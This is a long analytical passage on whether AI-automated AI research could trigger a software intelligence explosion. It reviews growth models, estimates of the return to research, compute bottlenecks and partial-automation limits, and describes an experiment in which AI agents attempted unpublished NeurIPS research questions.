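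Another objection is that some AI research requires knowledge from outside AI. A company that wants its model to give better medical advice needs realistic cases and somebody who can tell whether the answers are right. According to Transformer, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Ege Erdil, whose company Mechanize makes training data for automating software engineering, both expect the need for real-world data to slow progress. Erdil says that the world contains so much detail that "you need to see it" and can't just reason about it. Davidson's reply, that AI companies produce the data on AI research themselves, is compatible with this. An AI system could find a more efficient training algorithm without knowing any medicine, so a lack of medical data wouldn't prevent an explosion from starting. But building a good medical dataset is also part of an AI company's work,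 so a system that could improve algorithms but not build such datasets would have automated only the part of AI research that feeds back into AI research.

Lambert also argues that current AI is broad and is becoming reliable at many tasks. In 2025 he saw no sign that language models were becoming superhuman in a narrow field, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did in Go. AlphaGo got so far ahead because it only had to play Go, and every game ended in a clear win or loss. AI research is not so self-contained. If Lambert is right, AI will get better at AI research as it gets better at most other tasks, and an intelligence explosion is unlikely to come long before general AI.

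But Lambert observes in the same essay that AI gets better at a domain when developers focus on it, "not really by accident". Every frontier company has a reason to focus on AI research, so AI could become good at it before law or medicine, even if the same broad model does all three. A comment below his Interconnects post points out that AI 2027, the scenario he was criticizing, treats the messier parts of research as hard. It assumes that, after AI has mastered coding, people working without AI help would still need about five years to build a system that could do the rest. Lambert's disagreement with the scenario is therefore partly about how long that would take.

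Lambert's later view is closer to the middle. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he describes coding assistants as superhuman and accepts that self-improvement is real, but he rejects a fast take-off because he expects friction at every stage. He writes that the more agents a company sets to work on a problem, the more they repeat one another, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

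### AI agents try unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested the messy part of research directly. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and asked AI agents to write their own papers on the same central questions. The submissions weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers behind each submission, who had spent months on its question, then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

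One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus rented GPUs and web access.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1. But the engineering went well. Without human help, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU environments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

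The agents began to struggle when those hypotheses failed. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper claiming that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

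A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts through about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting over.

This gap between reviewing and doing could matter a great deal. If an AI reviewer can reliably recognize weak research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train research judgement, much as they train coding. The experiment can't show whether that would work, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

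A second run on the tables question used GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. This agent found a real-world dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial changes to the data, but it made similar mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money was gone before it began testing a candidate solution at larger scale, and it then had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

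Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and they plan further experiments with newer models. Still, the two main runs didn't fail for lack of money, since both agents had so much left. More time might not have helped either, because both gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

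The weaknesses also look general. Somebody who can't recognize a dead end or plan a week's work would struggle in most professions, so automating AI research may require an ability that general AI also requires and that AI still lacks. That makes it more likely that automated AI research and general AI will arrive close together. But Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving well-defined scores, AI could take over a large share without the judgement that these agents lacked.

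### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project separates the same two abilities in its forecasts. Its model tracks how well AI can code, and how good its *research taste* is, meaning its skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. AI Futures Project uses them to define a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | Requires generality? |
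|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can also match the project's best human researcher in research taste, which makes all human researchers obsolete | Not by definition |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is further above the best researcher than the best is above the median one, by a factor of two | Not by definition |
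| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes |

Each milestone has a more exact test. An automated coder must be able to replace every human programmer on a present-day AI project, using 5% of the project's computing power, and keep the project running as fast as it would with human programmers who had no AI help. A superhuman AI researcher must pass this test too. With at most another 1% of the computing power, it must also supply as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the project's best researcher, though despite its name it doesn't have to be better than that person.

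The test for the superintelligent AI researcher uses standard deviations, a measure of how far someone is from a group's average. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI system has to be six above that researcher, or nine above the median. Neither this milestone nor the two before it includes any work outside AI research.

Top-human-expert-dominating AI is the first milestone that requires generality. Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Artificial superintelligence must do the same range of jobs far better.

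The list seems to put automated research before general AI partly because its first general milestone requires AI to equal *top* experts. AI Futures Project avoids the term AGI when it defines milestones, and its model has no milestone for general AI in the broad sense, which only has to match skilled people. The project also describes the model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough. An AI system could be as good as an ordinary accountant, lawyer and programmer before any system could equal the best AI researcher at a leading company. General AI would then have come first, even if every milestone on the list arrived in the expected order.

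## When does AI-driven research speed itself up, and when does it fade?

Suppose AI systems can do all of AI research, whether or not they are good at anything else. Progress would jump immediately, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the computers used to train a frontier model could also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. They guess that AI software, which was doubling in efficiency about every six months, might then double every month or two. The jump could be smaller at first. If an AI system needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

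After the jump, every gain in efficiency lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. If the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty, progress keeps speeding up. Otherwise the speed-up fades, and an explosion that began before general AI might end before general AI arrives.

### The Jones law

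Most recent models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. In Ord's notation, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they are only 52% faster, because some of them try the same ideas or have to wait for one another.

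The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage rate of improvement has halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. That fits the evidence Cunningham and colleagues cite from fields ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

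Growth stays steady when L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the workforce grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate. When r is 2, for example, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

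Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is L = CA, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. This assumes that better methods make finished models cheaper to run by as much as they make training cheaper. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, it rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows.

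The return r differs from the exponent p in the standard growth equation, where p = 1 + λ − β, or equivalently 1 + β(r − 1). Both have their threshold at 1, but they differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Ord uses r for the exponent, so his values can't be compared directly with other people's estimates of the return to research.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same computers can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress fades even though the workforce doubles each time. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers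 than the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and efficiency goes to infinity after eight months. The two cases correspond to an r of about 0.6 and 1.7.

### How fast progress would accelerate or fade

Even when r is above 1, growth can speed up gradually rather than explode suddenly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency (A) makes growth about 7% faster (because 2^0.1 is about 1.07). If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and each doubling makes growth about 13% slower.

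| Time since full automation | Efficiency when r = 1.2 | Efficiency when r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 years | 23 times | 10 times |
| 3 years | 170 times | 24 times |
| 5 years | 65,000 times | 95 times |
| 7 years | 1.1 trillion times | 280 times |

After a year, efficiency in the two cases differs by only about 15%. Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree by much more than that, so nobody could tell from one year's total whether progress was accelerating.

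In the accelerating case, the asymptote comes after about seven and a half years. Progress sustains itself from the first day but takes years to become explosive. Efficiency rises 30-fold in the fifth year, equivalent to about three years of progress at the recent rate of threefold a year. The gain in the seventh year is equivalent to about ten years of progress at that rate. By then efficiency has risen by 12 orders of magnitude, which Forethought estimates is the most that software can improve, so the equation would no longer apply.

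The speed also depends on λ. If r is still 1.2, the asymptote comes after about four and a half years when there is no duplicated effort (λ is 1), and after nearly 15 years when λ is 0.3. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore has separate parameters for r and for the diminishing returns to parallel labour, as well as for the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

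Progress that fades can also be very fast for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, no effort is duplicated and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months, so years of progress fit into months even though the process doesn't sustain itself. If r is 3 instead, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the curve reaches its vertical asymptote in less than three months.

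The return to research wouldn't stay constant either. It has to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, because more research would no longer help. Eth and Davidson conclude that the sooner AI takes over AI research, the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does. This slightly favours an explosion before general AI, since AI systems that took over research early would have more easy improvements left to find.

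### Estimates of the return to research

If human research follows the Jones law, researchers can estimate r before any automation happens. They need to know how fast a kind of software has improved and how fast the effort to improve it has grown. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for five kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
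|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming (optimization under linear constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little practice a system needs) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and SAT solvers are very different from language models. Computer vision is much more similar to language models, but its interval is consistent with both acceleration and fading. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate is below 1.

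All of these estimates depend on how well the data capture research effort. Eth and Davidson point out that the vision estimate uses the number of researchers in the field, so it would be wrong if their average quality had changed. A head count also leaves out people in other fields whose ideas proved useful. The estimate also measures the training efficiency of vision systems, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently finished models run.

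Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Rapid progress in a field attracts researchers, so progress and effort could rise together even if the extra researchers contributed little. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil and his co-authors found a statistically significant effect of effort on progress in chess, but they could not correct for the effect of progress on effort. They also warn that simply dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort probably overstates the return in chess by a lot.

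Eth and Davidson use that kind of division to estimate r for algorithms in general. Across many classes of algorithm, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They advise taking this "with an especially large grain of salt". Programmers mostly write software for other purposes, so their numbers are a very indirect measure of research on algorithms.

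They then adjust the estimates for AI. Better training methods combine with better ways of using finished models, which might double r. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess is between 1 and 4. But all the historical data come from periods when computing power was growing, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. For a software explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed, they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the geometric mean of the final range is 1, the value that separates acceleration from fading.

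The most recent estimate has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort and average the growth of all inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff at frontier companies and compute for experiments each roughly tripled every year, as did pretraining efficiency, so r is about 1.

This number depends heavily on the choice of data. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as one estimate for all stages of training suggests, the same calculation gives an r of 2.1. With the 2.5-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues found for large models, it gives 0.8. Total staff may also be a poor guide to the number of researchers, and the calculation leaves out the compute companies use to run AI for their own research, because they don't publish the figures. Including it would make recent research effort grow faster and r smaller. The method also assumes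 that efficiency has grown at a steady rate, which will be less and less true if AI is already speeding up research.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

Substituting CA for L treats researchers as the only input to research, which leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Most ideas need testing, and experiment compute doesn't grow in a software explosion, so a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

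Economists describe how two inputs combine with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = [αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is the effective research effort, E is experiment compute, L is labour, and α is the weight on compute. ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits F however much labour there is.

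When ρ is −1 and α is ½, research speeds up like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, so it moves 1.8 times as fast. Even if they think infinitely fast, the experiments take just as long as before, so the project moves only twice as fast.

The ceiling is higher with other values of ρ. In the table below, α is again ½, and experiment compute stays at today's level. The last column gives the ceilings from Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). The other speeds follow from the same formula.

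| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |

Epoch AI used this function to argue against a software explosion. A study of American manufacturing had found a ρ of about −0.4 for labour and capital. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make research only about six times as fast. Progress would then slow again as ideas became harder to find.

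Economists also express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). It measures how much a company's ratio of compute to labour changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what different values of σ would mean for a software explosion:

- If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and the condition for explosive growth is the familiar one that r is above 1.
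- If σ is exactly 1 (so ρ is 0), there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. The condition is that r multiplied by 1−α is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and explosive growth requires β to be negative. In other words, ideas would have to get easier to find as AI improved.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would let even a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion.

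In the middle case, Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies minimize their costs, the weight of each input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also has a weight of one third in AI research, r has to be above 3 for a software explosion. They estimate that r is only about 1, so an explosion could fail even without a hard ceiling.

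### What companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per researcher. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the ratio shouldn't change. They collected estimates of wages, staff numbers, GPU rental prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

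In the baseline version, research uses raw compute, and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58. If the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages, a company would then use about 380 times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

In an alternative version of the model, research uses experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

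The results conflict because a given calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that a single experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If compute is priced per calculation, this looks like companies replacing staff with a cheaper input. But if it is priced per frontier experiment, companies were spending a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising fastest, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

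Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The baseline has better data. But taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

A more basic weakness in the data is that no company published its research compute for every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. The regression uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee, so under this assumption the same quantity appears on both sides. The estimate of σ then reflects only how staff numbers varied with prices among companies with similar training runs, and gives almost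 no information about experiments.

Assuming a fraction of one third could distort the estimate of σ if the true fraction changed over time, but a constant error wouldn't affect it. Epoch AI's much higher figure for OpenAI's experiment compute in 2024 shows how uncertain this part of the data is. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

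In his April 2025 reply to Epoch AI, written a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Davidson doubts that estimates from the rest of the economy apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while in a software explosion AI labour would grow by several factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everybody at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times.

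Companies can also reorganize their work to suit the inputs they have. In the short run, doubling a factory's workers without adding machines raises output little, but over decades industries invent new ways of producing things, and a ρ of 0 fits long-run growth quite well. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might reorganize AI research within days or weeks. They could, for example, run smaller experiments or concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better scaffolds, and only one such route has to work.

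He also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company today, he thinks the company would surely progress more than ten times as fast, and probably more than 30 times. This would put ρ between −0.2 and 0. But this is an intuition about something nobody has observed, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably reject it.

But many ways to save compute depend on good judgement. Researchers have to know which small experiments will predict the results of large ones, and when a disappointing result means an idea is hopeless. Poor judgement was the main weakness of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. If the first AI systems to automate research are excellent at engineering but have mediocre judgement, they might need more compute per discovery than the best human researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments would therefore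 be most serious for an intelligence explosion that starts early, with systems whose abilities are uneven.

Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it is needed to run them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to the CES function then double, and so does research effort, whatever ρ is. Explosive growth again requires only that r is above 1.

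This works if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain useful. But if researchers always need experiments close to the frontier, the bottleneck returns, because better algorithms make the final training run more powerful as well as the experiments. A company that uses all its chips to train each new frontier model then can't run any more frontier-sized experiments than before.

Davidson answers that if progress depended on experiments near the frontier, it should have slowed over the previous decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments that were possible fell sharply, yet progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that companies can manage with fewer large experiments. But total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously in the same decade, so it doesn't show that progress would continue if compute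 stopped growing.

Companies can partly replace large experiments by extrapolating from small ones. Eth and Davidson give the example of OpenAI predicting some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But to sustain acceleration, AI would have to keep learning to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a full training run. Whitfill and Wu explain that if experiments at a thousandth of full size are always good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the number still doesn't grow over time.

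Davidson's final estimate is a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware. This is a much more demanding outcome than accelerating growth. He also thinks that a ρ between −0.2 and 0 would make little difference early in an explosion. By his own formula, though, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2, which could mean that a project takes three years instead of one.

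### Algorithms that need bigger computers

Even with enough experiments, better algorithms might not help much on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising algorithmic quality further has no effect until the company gets more chips.

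The finding that efficiency has improved faster at large scale than at small scale suggests that real algorithms are somewhat like this. Eth and Davidson raise the related worry that researchers may have found the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing, so ideas would become scarce much more quickly if the scale stopped growing.

But this pattern could also result from what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies expected to have much more compute every year, so they had good reason to develop methods that would work best on bigger computers. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that suit the chips they already had. Nobody knows how many such methods there are, because researchers have had little reason to search for them.

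### Testing the bottleneck by experiment

These disputes are hard to settle with past data, because compute, staff and model size all grew together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and then compare their progress. This would be expensive. Companies could spend less by varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people, and less still by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

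The CES function suggests that the survey would reveal little about the ceiling. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the labour makes research 41% faster if ρ is 0, 40% faster if it is −0.2 and 33% faster if it is −1. Managers can't estimate speedups that precisely, and a real experiment would need very many teams to tell the first two apart. With a hundred times the labour, research would be 10, 6 and 2 times as fast, respectively. A company could run that experiment with AI labour, but not with human researchers. The results would apply only to the AI systems tested, and later systems with better judgement might need fewer experiments to make the same progress.

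## Can an explosion begin while people still do part of the research?

AI can speed up its own development long before it can do all of AI research. But any necessary work that people still do limits how fast the research can go. An explosion can still begin, and it can continue if the human part of the work shrinks fast enough.

### The limit from the remaining human work

If a research project needs every task done and AI instantly does a share f of the work, the project can go at most 1/(1−f) times as fast, because people still take as long as before to do the rest. The maximum speedup is 2 times if f is 50%, 10 times if it is 90% and 100 times if it is 99%. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when only some of its steps are sped up.

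Real gains would be smaller, because AI's share of the work also takes time. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, a 100-day project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5. The formula also assumes that people can put all the time they save into the remaining tasks. But a programmer who no longer needs to write code may be much worse than a senior colleague at choosing research directions.

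If f stops rising, the speed-up wears off as ideas get harder to find. For example, under the Jones law with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, if efficiency is tripling every year when AI suddenly takes over 90% of the work, research effort rises tenfold and the growth rate rises about fourfold (10^0.6). About 16 months later, efficiency has risen 16-fold and the growth rate is back where it started. The same gain would have taken two and a half years at the old rate, so the speed-up falls well short of an explosion.

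### When AI can make up for the missing tasks

The limit of 1/(1−f) applies when nothing AI produces can replace the work it can't do, but sometimes AI output can replace that work. For example, an AI system that can't tell which of twenty ideas is best could test all twenty, so that a person only had to read the results. This takes more compute but less human judgement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a limit that allows for such substitution:

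[1/(1−f)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks rather than between compute and labour. When σ is 0, tasks can't replace one another at all, and the formula reduces to 1/(1−f). When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit of this kind. In between, the limit rises very quickly:

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
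| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 134,000 times |

Nobody has estimated σ for the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of how AI might automate the whole economy. The figures in the table also assume unlimited AI labour on every task that AI can do, so research would normally be much slower than they suggest.

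### When the human share keeps shrinking

The simple limit doubles each time the human share of the research halves. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore doubles it, just as going from nothing to 50% does. Planned Obsolescence describes a loop in which the human share shrinks with each generation of models.

AI research can accelerate even if people always do part of it. Suppose AI does its part instantly, people need 24 months to develop the first generation, and each generation halves the share of the work left to them. If each generation takes 50% more work than the one before, the next ones take 18 months, 13.5 months, about 10 months, and so on. Ignoring training time, infinitely many generations fit into eight years, with people doing some of the research for each. If each generation instead takes two and a half times as much work as the last, the first three take 24, 30 and 37.5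 months, so progress slows even though AI's share of the research keeps rising.

### Capability and efficiency

This example still assumes unlimited AI labour. But a company has a limited number of chips, and it has to spread them over more work when its AI can do more kinds of task. Tadepalli therefore separates two ways AI progress feeds back into research. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

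The standard equation counts AI researchers only by quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and uses a model in which no number of AI copies can do a task that is beyond their ability. But within a single task, the model still treats many mediocre attempts as equal to a few excellent ones.

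Progress in both capability and efficiency matters. If a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips supply AI labour worth another 1,000, total effort can't exceed 2,000 even if AI can do 99% of the tasks, so more capability would barely help. If the chips instead supply the labour of a million researchers but AI can do only 90% of the tasks, effort can't exceed 10,000 when σ is 0, and more efficiency would barely help.

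In the model, both depend on a general level of AI technology, A:

- The human share of tasks is A^(−μ), so a 1% rise in A shrinks it by about μ%.
- Research output per unit of compute is proportional to A^η, so a 1% rise in A raises it by about η%.

Progress in A follows the Jones law, with research effort in place of the number of researchers. With human labour and chips fixed, growth keeps accelerating only if both of these inequalities hold:

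- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1
- **Capability:** λμ/[(1−σ)β] > 1

Each left-hand side is a return to research. The efficiency return is the familiar r, measured by how efficiently finished models run. The capability return is how many times the limit set by the remaining human work doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

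In models that assume full automation, an explosion requires only the efficiency condition. Dropping that assumption adds a second condition, but an explosion no longer has to wait for full automation. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though the human share never reaches zero, because the speed at which AI takes over tasks matters, not whether any are left for people.

The human share of the work becomes tiny, though. At Tadepalli's central estimates, every doubling of cumulative research effort divides that share by about 2.5. If people started with half the work, five doublings would leave them with about 0.5%. An explosion could therefore begin with AI that lacked research judgement, but it could continue only if AI acquired that judgement or needed less and less of it from people.

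### Whether recent progress meets both conditions

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates. The central estimate for efficiency is that the compute needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

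Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public list of which AI research tasks are automated. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If 46% of that growth comes from better software, as an earlier estimate suggests, software alone would double the horizon about every nine and a half months.

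Tadepalli then converts longer horizons into the share of research work that AI can do. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests. In the fitted distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

That number is based on only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's suite that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while some AI research takes far longer and is much messier. If the fit includes all tasks over one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. If tasks also can't replace one another (σ = 0), it falls to about 0.5.

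The estimate of the efficiency return is just as fragile. It combines four estimates of efficiency growth and gives half the weight to one based on the falling price of running openly available models. Weighting all four equally would lower the return to about 0.92, so growth would eventually fade. The lowest estimate, a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, counts only improvements that don't depend on bigger computers. It gets only a sixth of the weight, although an explosion without new chips might have to rely mostly on such improvements.

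To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect the spread of published evidence rather than a considered forecast. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

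Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. This suggests that a shortage of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than delays caused by people, which are the usual worry about partial automation. The model leaves out experiment compute, which could hold up research even if both conditions were met. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any person as only a cheaper way of doing the same task, so it may underestimate the effect of superhuman research taste.

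### Growth spurts

Tadepalli's two conditions concern who does the research, but progress can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the technology. For example, AI might greatly speed up some calculations in a training run but not the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvements to produce growth spurts rather than lasting acceleration.

In their simplest example, training has two necessary parts, and the compute costs of the two add up:

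1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall algorithmic efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. AI improves only the second part, so A₁ stays fixed. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1, and a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 for each part.

| A₂ | Cost of part 1 | Cost of part 2 | Total cost | A | Rise in A from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
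| 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 20 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Infinite | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 | 0% |

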